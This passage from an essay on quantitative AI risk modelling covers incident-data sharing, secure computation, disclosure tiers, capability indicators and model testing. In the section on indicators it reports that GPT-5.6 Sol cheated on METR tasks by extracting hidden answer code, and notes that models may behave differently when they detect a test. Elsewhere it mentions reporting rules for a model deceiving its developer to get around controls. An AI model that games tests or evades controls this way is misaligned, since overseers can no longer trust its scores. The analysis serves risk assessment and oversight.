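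Neither the aviation reports nor the malpractice claims give a rate, because nobody knows what share of mistakes pilots report, and claims files do not record how many operations went well. These systems are useful for finding new hazards and explaining how they happen. An AI version would help modellers draw risk pathways but not work out how often each one occurs.

INPO has more power over its members. American nuclear operators founded it after Three Mile Island, knowing that another accident at any plant could threaten them all. Its inspectors visit each plant about every two years. The ratings are confidential, but chief executives hear how their plants compare, and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance costs. Unplanned shutdowns per reactor fell from several a year in the early 1980s to fewer than one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its supervision over the same period,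 and INPO, a private institute, might have achieved much less without a regulator's support.

Trout and colleagues want several of these institutions for AI. Insurers would run a shared incident database like CyberAcuView's, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency, would hold voluntary anonymised reports, as NASA does. AI would have its own information-sharing centre, and the law would require disclosure of severe incidents. Insurers often guard their claims data because it helps them set better prices than their competitors. Trout and colleagues expect that advantage to fade quickly in AI, because last year's claims are a poor guide to the risks of this year's agents. If they are right, insurers have less to lose by sharing.

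### What AI developers share now

The main channel for sharing data between competing developers is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, all of them signed an agreement to share information about flaws that let people bypass a model's safeguards, threats from people trying to break into or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). Members may use what they receive only for nine safety and security purposes, such as testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents (Frontier Model Forum, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, 2026). The Forum also set up legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust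 law.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) and details of security flaws and improved safety protocols. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that the exchange also helped the Forum develop tests and guidance for biology and cybersecurity questions that have both harmless and dangerous uses. The Forum reports "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms but gives no figures. Its director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee that the Forum depends on industry support.

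The larger gap for a risk modeller is that all three categories in the agreement describe hazards, and none covers how many people use each model, how many incidents occurred or what they cost. A modeller with full access to the exchange could list more ways for an attack to succeed but could not calculate an average annual loss.

Members have also used the Forum to protect their businesses. In April 2026, the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were exchanging information on attempts to train rival models on their models' outputs. According to one unnamed source, American officials estimated that this cost US developers billions of dollars a year in profit. The cooperation could also help safety, since a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. But it also suggests that rivals cooperate most readily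 against a common enemy, and they have no such incentive to share counts of their own failures.

Incident-reporting laws require some disclosure, but to governments rather than competitors. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives signatories between two and 15 days to file a first report, depending on the harm.

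Many near misses will fall outside these laws. Under SB 53, a stolen model or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. The only other incidents that count are harm that has already reached the catastrophic level and a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would apparently qualify only under the deception criterion.

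The Forum prefers that companies share lower-severity incidents and precursors voluntarily. It argues that broad reporting duties would bury the serious cases under trivial ones, and that companies will share less if taking part in a forum can trigger a duty to report. It also warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports when regulators expect a full explanation of the cause. Regulators could easily fix the last problem by asking for the basic facts first and the cause later. The first two concerns are reasonable, although the Forum's members are the companies that would have to report.

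Nuclear plants have to file reports, but if AI developers share data voluntarily, modellers have to guess how much is missing. One compromise would be to require developers to file a short standard entry for every near miss above a set level, giving its date, type and the number of steps completed, and to keep detailed accounts voluntary. A regulator could then count near misses without reading hundreds of long reports.

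Developers learn little from each other's mandatory reports. California keeps the reports out of its public records and will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027. There are so few large developers that readers of the summaries may still be able to guess which company an unusual incident involved.

The Forum plans to pilot sharing with AI companies that are not members and is exploring exchanges with governments. In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that those three companies hope to launch their own standards body, without government oversight, by the end of the year or in early 2027. Such a body could at least settle what counts as an incident, which developers have to agree on before anyone can add up their counts.

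### Computing a total without showing the records

The simplest way to pool data is to send everything to a third party that all the contributors trust. The third party can correct errors, notice when two companies have reported the same incident, and ask what happened. But someone could steal the data or release it by accident. Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* explains that companies have often refused to join such schemes for these reasons. A court could also order the third party to hand over the records.

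A *secure enclave* replaces the third party with a protected area inside a computer chip. Contributors can check which program the enclave is running before they send encrypted records, which the chip decrypts only inside that area. Enclaves are fast enough for complicated models, but contributors have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves.

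*Secure multi-party computation* lets contributors calculate a joint result without giving anyone their records. The simplest version splits each number into random pieces. Suppose developers A, B and C had 12, 7 and 3 incidents. Each developer picks two random numbers from 0 to 99, then chooses a third so that all three add up to its count modulo 100, which means ignoring the hundreds. A's pieces could be 55, 80 and 77, which add up to 212, or 12 modulo 100.

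| | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C | Sum | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 55 | 80 | 77 | 212 | 12 |
| Developer B | 20 | 31 | 56 | 107 | 7 |
| Developer C | 90 | 8 | 5 | 103 | 3 |
| Sum of pieces | 165 | 119 | 138 | | |
| Announced | 65 | 19 | 38 | 122 | 22 |

Each developer keeps one piece of its own number and sends one of the other two to each rival. It then adds the three pieces it holds and announces the last two digits of the sum. The announced numbers add up to 122, and the last two digits give the correct total of 22. Developer A has received the piece 20 from B, but B could have produced that piece with any count from 0 to 99, so A learns nothing about B's count from it. The limit of 100 has to be larger than any possible total, because the method would also give 22 if the developers had 122 incidents.

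The total itself still reveals information about the individual counts. A knows that it had 12 incidents, so B and C must have had ten between them. If A and C share their counts, they can work out that B had seven. If only A and B took part, the total would be 19, and each could subtract its own count to find the other's. No encryption can prevent this, because the developers can infer these counts from the total they agreed to calculate. Computing the total again without C would also reveal C's count, since the total would fall from 22 to 19.

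The method also can't verify the counts. If C reports zero incidents instead of its actual three, everyone sees a total of 19, and only C can work out that the correct total is 22. Honest developers can also produce a meaningless total if A counts every blocked attempt and B counts only attempts that did damage. Encryption makes these errors harder to find because nobody can look at the entries and ask about a strange one.

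*Differential privacy* protects the result by adding random noise to it. A method meets the standard if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε gives more privacy. If ε is 1, the factor is about 2.7. With enough noise to protect a single incident, the published total would be within three of the true 22 about 95% of the time. But a developer probably wants to hide its whole count. If that count could be as high as 20, the noise has to be 20 times larger, and the 95% range for the published total would run from −38 to 82.

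Frequent updates weaken the protection further. If the developers publish 12 monthly figures based on the same records, each with ε set to 1, the guarantee for the year allows a factor of e^12, or about 160,000. Census offices can use differential privacy because the noise hardly affects totals from millions of records, but with a handful of AI developers, the noise may be larger than the true figure.

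### SCRAM: pooling losses from cyber attacks

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have tried this kind of computation on real losses. *SCRAM* (de Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020) describes their platform, Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement. Each company fills in a spreadsheet about its defences and losses and encrypts it. The platform adds up the matching cells without decrypting them, and the companies then use their separate keys to decrypt only the totals.

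MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* reports that seven companies contributed 50 incidents to the first computation, though a later paper by the team puts the number of companies at six. Their revenues averaged $24 billion. The costliest failures involved malicious software, traffic through unauthorised network ports and poor management of security logs, each with total losses above $1 million. Every company reported blocking unauthorised ports, yet attacks through them caused many of the expensive losses. Either the defence often failed or some companies didn't have it fully in place, and totals alone can't show which.

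The later study covered 25 members of one industry's information-sharing organisation, with combined revenues of about $23 billion, less than one average company in the first group. Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, in *Mind the Gap*, collected ratings of 22 security measures and all incidents that cost more than $5,000 between January 2021 and June 2023. The 25 firms reported four incidents, with total losses of $580,000:

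4 incidents / (25 firms × 2.5 years) = 0.064 incidents per firm per year

0.064 × $145,000 average loss = $9,280 per firm per year

The low losses surprised the companies, and several suggested that firms with good security had been more likely to join. If so, a firm outside the group could expect to lose more.

Reynolds and colleagues wanted to give each firm its own estimate, so they multiplied the average by a "defense gap index":

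Index = e^(−4.796x)

Here x is how far the firm's security is above or below the group's average, with more weight on the security measures whose failures had cost the most. A firm 30% below average has an x of −0.3 and an index of about 4.2, which raises its expected loss to about $39,000 a year. Firms can make this calculation privately. The curve is much less certain than the group's average, because the researchers fitted it to only three points, one of which is the average itself. For each of the other two, they had to estimate the loss from a broad range and assume how good the security was at the firm that suffered it.

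The study also shows how much totals can reveal. To estimate the largest loss, the researchers started with the $580,000, subtracted plausible amounts for the smaller losses and settled on $450,000. They also published the losses due to each failed security measure: $325,000, $90,000, $75,000, $75,000 and $15,000. When a firm blamed several measures for one incident, the platform split the loss equally between them, so no single incident could have cost more than $325,000. A loss split three ways, for example, could be at most $225,000, three times the third-largest figure. The $450,000 estimate could be right only if it combined two incidents at one firm. Losses of $325,000, $150,000, $75,000 and $30,000 would match every published total. Other sets would too, but a participant that knew its own loss could narrow them down further.

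Differential privacy would make this harder by adding noise, but the platform had few contributors and could tolerate little noise, so Pence looked for an alternative in *Beyond Cryptography*, an MIT thesis on the platform. AI developers would face the same difficulty, since their group would be smaller than the 25 firms and its members would differ far more from one another. If one developer handled half of all agent tasks, the total would mostly describe that developer.

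Secure computation suits some of the information better than the rest. It could produce a regular total of incidents and losses across six or more developers, which nobody has today. It could also count the firms that depend on two providers at once, if the providers used the same customer identifiers. It would be of little use for threat scenarios, whose value lies in details that experts have to read and debate. MIT's researchers thought they would need 70 or 80 companies to estimate the dollar cost of particular defences failing, which is many times the number of frontier AI developers.

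### Safe harbours

Legal protection may encourage honest reporting more than cryptography does. A safe harbour protects a company from certain legal consequences if the company meets set conditions. It can cover either what the company reports or how the company behaves.

The aviation system protects reports, and an AI version could prevent regulators and plaintiffs from using a near-miss report against a developer that filed it promptly. Victims should still be able to sue over the incident itself using evidence from other sources, and the protection should not cover crimes or false reports. The public would then lose little, because without the protection the developer might never have written the report.

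In *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters*, Weitzner (2024) proposes a broader protection that covers a firm's conduct. A firm would meet its legal duty of security if it had set aside enough to cover its expected losses. It would calculate those losses from its peers' pooled data and adjust them for its own defences. In his example for American municipalities, a town with average security would have to be able to cover a $157,688 incident, compared with $748,729 for a town with security 30% below average.

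This rewards good security, and the standard changes as the data change. But the towns rate their own defences, and a town that overstates them will calculate a smaller loss and need less money to qualify. The approach also works only for losses that an organisation can pay for. An AI developer can't set aside enough money for a pandemic, and protecting it from lawsuits would leave the victims with the remaining cost. For catastrophic risks, it seems better to protect reports and apply the ordinary rules of liability to conduct.

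### Tiered disclosure

Even with legal protection, a developer can't give everyone the same information. Jackson and colleagues call for disclosure that is both transparent and tiered, so that recipients get different levels of detail according to their role and clearance. For a shared risk model, the tiers might look like this:

| Recipient | What they receive |
|---|---|
| The public | Exceedance curves, total incidents, methods and the history of updates |
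| Insurers and large customers | Failure rates by sector and type of system |
| Participating developers | Pooled rates, and safeguard failures they need to repair |
| Regulators and independent auditors | Each developer's records and the evidence for each parameter |
| A few specialists with security clearance | The detailed steps of threat scenarios |

Britain's National Risk Register already works in a similar way, as the public version of a classified assessment.

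The secrecy in tiered disclosure prevents outsiders from checking the result. The developers, who would all benefit from a low estimate, could agree on an unjustifiably low probability for one step of a pathway and publish a reassuring total without anyone outside the group knowing. Scientists usually find errors like this by letting critics with no stake in the answer examine the data, but under tiered disclosure those critics may not have access.

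Supporters of tiers can reply that publishing everything would give attackers a list of the weakest safeguards, and that companies would stop contributing candidly. Even without the full records, outsiders can compare the published incident totals with press reports and insurance claims, and see whether an estimate changed after a new model came out. Auditors with access to the records can check the rest. Developers could help auditors by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of their records every quarter. The fingerprint would not disclose the records, but it would no longer match if a developer later altered an entry. This test would not catch an entry that was false from the start.

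The risk of misuse is a convincing reason to withhold jailbreaks and threat scenarios, but a much weaker reason to withhold totals. Knowing how many incidents developers had last quarter doesn't help anyone build a weapon. A developer that wants to keep that number secret is protecting its reputation or market position, and should have to justify the secrecy on those grounds.

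## Where unpredictable capabilities defeat the estimates

Even complete and honest records from every developer would describe only the AI systems that people have already used. A continuously updated risk model also has to estimate harm from systems released next month and from abilities that users have not yet discovered in existing ones. Unexpected capabilities can distort these estimates in several ways, and no single correction deals with them all.

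### Indicators that stop measuring

Modellers need a *key risk indicator*, a measurable sign of what an AI system can do, to estimate parameters such as the chance that an attacker completes one step of an attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses scores on two benchmarks of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, in nine risk models of cyber attacks. Another possible indicator is METR's *time horizon*, the time a human expert takes to do software tasks that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts.

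In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different answers:

| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Its evaluators know this indicator best, but they had to rely on judgement to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. They based that conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied.

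The effect on a risk estimate depends on how the modeller converts the time horizon into harm. If expected losses are proportional to the time horizon, the highest figure gives losses at least 24 times as large as the lowest. If each doubling beyond one hour adds $1 billion a year, the lowest figure gives annual losses of $3.5 billion and the highest gives $8.1 billion.

None of the scoring rules suits a model of cyber risk well. An agent that breaks into hidden files has shown a skill that a criminal would want, so scoring the attempt as a failure leaves out relevant evidence. But the agent may have succeeded only because the test was flawed, and that success doesn't show that it could do 100 hours of an expert's work. A modeller would do better to record cheating as a separate indicator.

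Indicators also fail when tests become too easy. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current set of tasks. Similarly, two AI systems that complete every task in Cybench and BountyBench would have the same estimated risk, even if one were far more capable. In either case, the modeller should report a lower bound, such as "at least 16 hours", and describe the resulting harm estimate as a lower bound too.

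Harder tests extend the range of capabilities that evaluators can measure, but they interrupt the series of estimates. When METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks in January, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 AI models it had measured with the old set, partly because some were no longer publicly available. The new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error, but a modeller who had calibrated a risk model on all 33 would have lost more than half of the data points. Evaluators could reduce the problem by running the old and new tests together for a time, but this would add work. Evaluating one AI model takes about 1,000 runs and typically occupies METR for at least one to two weeks.

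AI models may also behave differently when they detect a test, which would make their scores a poor guide to their behaviour in use.

### Capability that outruns the review

Even a good indicator is only correct for a while. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI estimated that METR's time horizon, measured at 80% reliability, was doubling every 4.2 months. If expected losses grew in proportion and doubled every four months, an estimate would become outdated quickly:

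| Time between reviews | Losses just before the next review, compared with the estimate | Average losses over the period, compared with the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.4 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |

An insurer that set its premium once a year would collect less than a third of what it needed. Monthly reviews would almost eliminate the shortfall in theory, but the measurement alone can take half a month, and evaluators skip some AI models. In May 2026, METR had no time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

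The table assumes smooth growth, but harm may not grow that way. Suppose one step of an attack takes an expert 40 hours and the best AI agents have a time horizon of ten hours. The agents may contribute little to that step for most of the next eight months, then complete it half the time by the end. That could make the whole attack possible for people who could never have attempted it before.

Forecasting the trend helps only if the forecast is accurate. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports on tasks that AI models answer without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted, as a median, that the time horizon on such tasks could exceed seven minutes by 2028, and estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Their rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, is 15 to 40 minutes. This estimate is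 uncertain because their tests are close to saturation, but even the low end of their wider range, eight minutes, is above the prediction for 2028.

Maintainers can respond by putting an expiry date on each estimate. Update triggers oblige them to act when they notice a change, whereas an expiry date takes effect even if nobody notices anything. Where experts supplied the model's probabilities, a simple version uses the highest AI capability they considered:

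Time to expiry = doubling time × log₂(highest capability covered / current capability)

If the experts considered AI systems with time horizons of up to 20 hours and the current best is ten hours, the estimate expires after one doubling, which takes four months. A new release that scores above 20 hours next week would make it expire then instead.

After an estimate expires, somebody still has to decide whether to release a product or renew a policy. The maintainers can agree in advance on a cautious figure to use until they finish the revision. They also need a rule against extending the expiry date without redoing the work, which a busy team will be tempted to do. Expiry dates also require experts to give estimates more often, but Jackson and colleagues report that experts who understand both AI and a particular threat are rare.

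### Steps that succeed or fail together

Suppose an attack has five steps, and an AI system completes each with a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9. The modeller considers the two values equally likely, so the average for each step is 0.5. If the steps vary independently, the chance of completing all five is:

0.5⁵ = 0.031, or 3.1%

But the same underlying skill may determine every step. In that case the AI system is either good at all of them or bad at all of them:

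(0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵) / 2 = 0.295, or 29.5%

The two calculations have the same average at each of the five steps, but the second result is more than nine times the first. A reviewer who checked the averages one by one would find no error in either calculation.

More detail can make the error worse. With ten steps of the same kind, the chance is 0.1% if they vary independently and 17.4% if they vary together, which is almost 180 times higher. A modeller who divides a pathway into finer steps and treats them as independent can therefore reduce the estimate of a serious risk to almost zero without any new evidence.

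Correlation also changes how much a modeller should learn from one test. If an AI system succeeds on its first attempt at the first step, its chance of completing the other four is 6.3% if the steps are independent. If its chances of success at each step rise and fall together, the figure is 59%, because success at one step is evidence of skill at the others.

Jackson and colleagues find that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent, although this is rarely justified. Estimating every relationship is laborious, since five parameters have ten pairs and ten parameters have 45. Modellers can do less work if they use Monte Carlo simulation, which samples the uncertain inputs at random many times. In each run, they can first draw one skill level for the AI system, then use it to set the probability of every step. In a five-parameter model, this replaces ten relationships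 with one assumption about how strongly skill affects each step.

That assumption is uncertain too, and Jackson and colleagues warn that such additions can introduce more uncertainty than they remove. When the modeller has no good evidence, publishing both bounds, here 3.1% and 29.5%, is better than assuming independence for convenience. However, bounds widen quickly. Three inputs that could each vary tenfold give a product that could vary a thousandfold, and readers who want a particular answer can quote whichever bound suits them.

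### Scenarios nobody has written down

A risk model adds up the risk from the scenarios that its developers thought of and had time to model. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues combine types of attacker, target and method, then select the most relevant combinations as scenarios. Five types of attacker, ten of target and ten of method would give 500 combinations, but SaferAI has published nine cyber models.

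The results for the nine scenarios differ too much to be scaled up to cover the rest. Murray and colleagues found that AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine, through different mechanisms and with no consistent advantage for skilled or unskilled attackers.

If the estimates for the modelled scenarios are about right, the estimated total harm is a lower bound because it leaves out other scenarios. An estimate of uplift is not always a lower bound, since a model that omits AI's help to defenders may overstate uplift. An overestimate for one scenario can also offset the omission of several others. Modellers therefore have to justify calling their estimates lower bounds.

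Two teams can roughly estimate how many scenarios they have missed by listing scenarios separately. Suppose one team lists 30, the other lists 24, and 12 appear on both lists. The method used earlier to estimate unreported incidents gives a total of about 60 scenarios (30 × 24 / 12), of which the teams have found 42. People who have read the same papers tend to think of the same attacks, so the real total is probably higher. The estimate does not show whether the missing 18 are trivial or include the worst scenario.

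The maintainers can also add an explicit allowance for scenarios missing from the list. If the listed scenarios have an average annual loss of $4 billion and probably account for between a fifth and a half of the total, the total is probably $8 billion to $20 billion a year. The shares are guesses, but leaving out the allowance means assuming that the list covers everything, which is even less likely to be right.

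### Losses with no stable average

Insurers often calculate a year's loss by drawing a random number of events and a random size for each. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) begins with this method. In its simplest example, the sizes follow an exponential distribution, which makes very large losses extremely rare. But catastrophic losses often have a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of a loss falls slowly as its size grows.

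A common heavy-tailed choice is the *Pareto distribution*. If the smallest loss is m, the chance that a loss Z exceeds a larger amount z is:

P(Z > z) = (m / z)^α

A smaller α gives a heavier tail. The average loss is αm / (α − 1) when α is above 1, and infinite when it is 1 or less. With a smallest loss of $1 million, small changes in α have very large effects:

| α | Median loss | Average loss | Average if no loss can exceed $1 billion | Chance that a loss exceeds $1 billion |
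|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.4 million | $2 million | $2.0 million | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1.5 | $1.6 million | $3 million | $2.9 million | 1 in 32,000 |
| 1.1 | $1.9 million | $11 million | $6.0 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1.05 | $1.9 million | $21 million | $6.8 million | 1 in 1,400 |

The median hardly changes between the last two rows, but the average almost doubles. A few dozen incidents are not enough to tell an α of 1.1 from one of 1.05. When α is 1.1, half of the average comes from the one loss in 2,000 that exceeds $1 billion. A modeller with records of 100 incidents would have only a 5% chance of having seen such a loss, and would usually calculate an average that was far too low. A single disaster could then multiply the modeller's estimate, even though the underlying risk had not changed.

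Real losses are finite, so a model with a very heavy tail needs a maximum loss, and its average then depends heavily on where the modeller sets that maximum. Insurers can take the maximum from the contract, which is one reason they can cover risks that governments struggle to estimate. For everyone else, it makes more sense to publish the average up to a stated loss and treat larger losses separately.

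Stress scenarios are one way to examine losses in the tail of the distribution. The American terrorism insurance programme gives insurers a detailed hypothetical attack and asks them to estimate their losses. In the 2024 version that Carpenter and colleagues quote, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta. The instructions specify the amount of explosive, the wind and the area affected, and the estimates cover property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. Insurers can make these estimates without knowing the shape of the tail, because they don't have to estimate the chance of the attack.

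In an AI version, every bank and hospital could be asked what would stop if a named provider's models went offline for ten days and the usual backup was already full. The answers would help in deciding how much reserve money or spare capacity to keep. But a stress scenario can't show whether that preparation is worth its cost compared with preparing for something else. Organisations may also prepare so closely for the published scenario that they neglect other scenarios.

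### Several models side by side

The problems so far concern a model's inputs or the events it includes. Its structure may also be wrong, and adjusting the inputs will not reveal that. Jackson and colleagues expect the field to need several models with different assumptions, and comparing their results may expose structural errors. Users can have more confidence in the results if they agree, and modellers can look for the assumption responsible if they don't.

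Suppose three models put the average annual loss at $0.3 billion, $1 billion and $20 billion. The median is $1 billion and the mean is $7.1 billion. If each model is equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct expected loss, but almost all of it comes from the third model. Someone who saw only the $7.1 billion would not know that two of the three models put the loss at $1 billion or less. It is better to publish the three figures and explain why the third is so much higher.

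Weather forecasters can use *Bayesian model averaging*, which gives more weight to models that have predicted better. They can check their forecasts against the weather every day, but AI risk modellers have no catastrophes to check theirs against, so their weights would mostly reflect opinions about which assumptions sound reasonable.

Agreement can also be misleading, because three teams that rely on the same benchmark and consult the same few experts may make the same mistake, and their similar answers would hide it. Building independent models takes more resources than running one model three times with different settings. Modellers are already short of resources, so building a second model may leave too little to keep the first up to date.

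### Whether the numbers mislead

Some critics object to probabilities even with all of these corrections. Carpenter and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Under the kind that the economist Frank Knight described in 1921, people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. Under "radical uncertainty", they can't even list the events. Carpenter and colleagues place advanced AI in the second category and argue that probability then loses much of its meaning.

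Standard probability theory requires non-overlapping outcomes that someone can describe. A modeller could make the probabilities sum to 100% by adding an outcome called "anything else" and giving it, say, 5%. But calculating an average loss also requires the size of each loss, and nobody knows how large the loss from "anything else" would be.

Regulators may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is, how to detect it and what it does to patients. Estimates of AI risk lack comparable knowledge of the harms involved. Medicine took over a century, according to Carpenter and colleagues, to develop the vocabulary, tests and reporting systems needed to count such harm, while AI has had a few years.

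Jackson and colleagues report a related worry about false precision. A very detailed model can appear accurate even when its inputs are weak, and small changes in assumptions that nobody can check may greatly change its results. Replacing human experts with AI models could increase this danger. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts and a set of language models simulating experts to estimate how much AI would help attackers. The human experts disagreed more as the benchmark tasks became harder. The simulated experts' estimates were less uncertain than the humans', especially for the more capable AI systems, so using them would narrow the error bars without adding evidence.

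SaferAI's researchers defend numbers mainly as a way to find and correct mistakes. A prediction that AI will "significantly" increase cyber losses is hard to prove wrong. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold increase and losses stay flat, the modellers know they have to review the model.

Numbers also show where experts disagree. Suppose two experts estimate annual losses from one type of attack:

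| | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 200 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of success | 1% | 10% |
| Damage per success | $10 million | $20 million |
| Annual loss | $100 million | $4 billion |

The two experts' totals differ by a factor of 40, and the largest part of the difference comes from their estimates of the chance of success, which a controlled trial could test directly. If one expert had called the risk "moderate" and the other "severe", they might not have found the main source of their disagreement.

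Defenders can add that every decision implies something about probability. A developer that releases an AI system for a benefit of $1 billion a year, knowing that it might cause a $5 trillion catastrophe, is acting as though the yearly chance is below 1 in 5,000. If its managers wouldn't defend that figure in public, they should probably reconsider the release. But a decision implies only an upper limit on the probability, and writing that limit down doesn't make it accurate.

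The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Carpenter and colleagues still want underwriters to assign probabilities to scenarios, after other people have imagined them in detail. Murray and colleagues currently advise against using their own exact figures for decisions. The critics' case is strongest against estimates of total risk, which include scenarios nobody thought of, and much weaker against an estimate for one well-defined step, which people can test.

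### Which harms suit numbers

In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative convened experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. Their memo, *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025), recommends numerical estimates where they are possible, and a systematic set of written scenarios where the error bars would be unacceptably large. The highest level of risk would be a scenario happening in full, and lower levels would correspond to parts of it appearing. If even scenarios are impossible, developers would use capability thresholds. Several contributors also work on SaferAI's models, so the memo is not an independent assessment of those models, but it does set limits on where their method applies.

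The memo does not specify when error bars are too large. One workable test is whether different values within them would lead to different decisions. If a safeguard costs $10 million a year and would prevent between $50 million and $5 billion in losses, the hundredfold uncertainty doesn't affect the decision to adopt it. But if the law allows a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe and the estimate ranges from 0.1% to 10%, regulators can't tell from the estimate whether the system is acceptable.

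Caputo and colleagues would also add a safety buffer that grows with the measurement error and the level of risk. Under a 1% limit, a developer might have to act at an estimated risk of 0.33% if the estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, and at 0.1% if it could be wrong by a factor of ten. The buffer gives developers a reason to measure risk better, but it could also block a safe system just because its risks are hard to measure.

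Outages are probably the easiest harm to quantify, since they are fairly frequent and have an obvious measure of severity. Cyber attacks are also suited to quantification. Caputo and colleagues point out that the field has a long record of losses from attacks that did not involve AI, and existing systems for reporting incidents. They also expect minor harms to come before major ones, because AI systems will exploit weak targets before well-defended ones. Modellers would then have time to correct their estimates, although the release of one very capable system could deprive them of that time.

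Biological attacks are harder to estimate because there have been so few. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of recent attacks sets an upper limit on their frequency. Thirty years without an engineered pandemic would rule out a rate above about one a decade. But the pandemic in the earlier example had a frequency 200 times lower than that, and those years came before today's AI systems. Modellers can test some individual steps, for example by measuring whether novices with an AI assistant complete harmless laboratory tasks more often than novices without one.

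Loss-of-control outcomes range from a deleted database to the end of human control over AI systems, so an average severity means very little. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover this risk eventually, but they have tested it mostly on cyber attacks. They do not claim that it works for diffuse harms such as job market disruption, which build up through many indirect effects. Caputo and colleagues consider damage to public information and to fundamental rights inherently qualitative. A count of false articles or wrongful arrests would leave out most of what people mean by losing trust in the news or equality before the law.

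These rankings may change, and some fields may become harder to model. Jackson and colleagues expect attacks carried out without AI to become harder to find as attackers adopt AI in ways that victims can't see. Cyber modellers would then lose the baseline that made their field the easiest place to start, and might have to measure uplift through experiments with recruited participants.

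## Testing the model and deciding what its numbers may be used for

Flood insurers can check their models against long records of floods, but AI modellers have no such record of catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can show that a model of catastrophes is accurate until some have happened, yet the model is meant to help people prevent them. Testers therefore have to check the parts of the model they can observe and judge how much they can infer about the rest. Experiments with recruited participants can provide some of these checks.

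### Tests that don't need a catastrophe

An exceedance curve makes predictions about ordinary years as well as catastrophic ones. If it is right, losses should exceed the 1-in-10-year level in about one year out of ten. Testing a single curve this way would take too long, but a modeller with separate curves for 20 industries gets 20 results every year, and about two of them should exceed that level. If eight did, bad luck would be an unlikely explanation, because a correct model would produce eight or more only about once in 2,400 years. This assumes that losses in different industries are independent. One outage at a large AI provider could push losses above that level in eight industries in the same year, so the test works best on losses that don't share a provider.

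The predicted change also has to be large enough for the data to rule it out. Murray and colleagues use a tenfold rise in cyber damage as an example. Losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center rose 33%, from $12.5 billion in 2023 to $16.6 billion in 2024. A tenfold rise would have brought them to $125 billion. To defend that prediction, a modeller would have to claim that victims had suddenly stopped reporting 87% of their losses. The same figures could not test a prediction that AI would add 10%, because the total changes by more than that for other reasons.

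Sources often disagree about how much damage an attack did, so a modeller who picks the source after seeing the figures can usually find one that fits the model. It is better to state, before the figures come out, which source and year will be used and how large an error would count as failure.

A model's accuracy on small losses is evidence of its accuracy on large ones only where both happen through some of the same steps. An hour-long outage and a ten-day outage affect the same customers, who rely on the same fallbacks, so frequent short outages can test much of the model for long ones. Fraud and an engineered pandemic share very few steps, so years of accurate predictions about fraud would provide almost no evidence that the model is accurate about the pandemic.

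For rare harms, a trial of a single step toward the harm may be the best evidence available. Jackson and colleagues suggest uplift studies, in which novices attempt a hacking challenge with unrestricted access to an AI model. If the risk model estimates their chance of success at 30%, about 15 of 50 novices should succeed. If only seven do, the estimate is probably too high, because a true rate of 30% would produce seven or fewer successes less than 1% of the time. The modeller has to make this comparison before updating the model with the trial's results, because the update will automatically bring the estimate into agreement with them.

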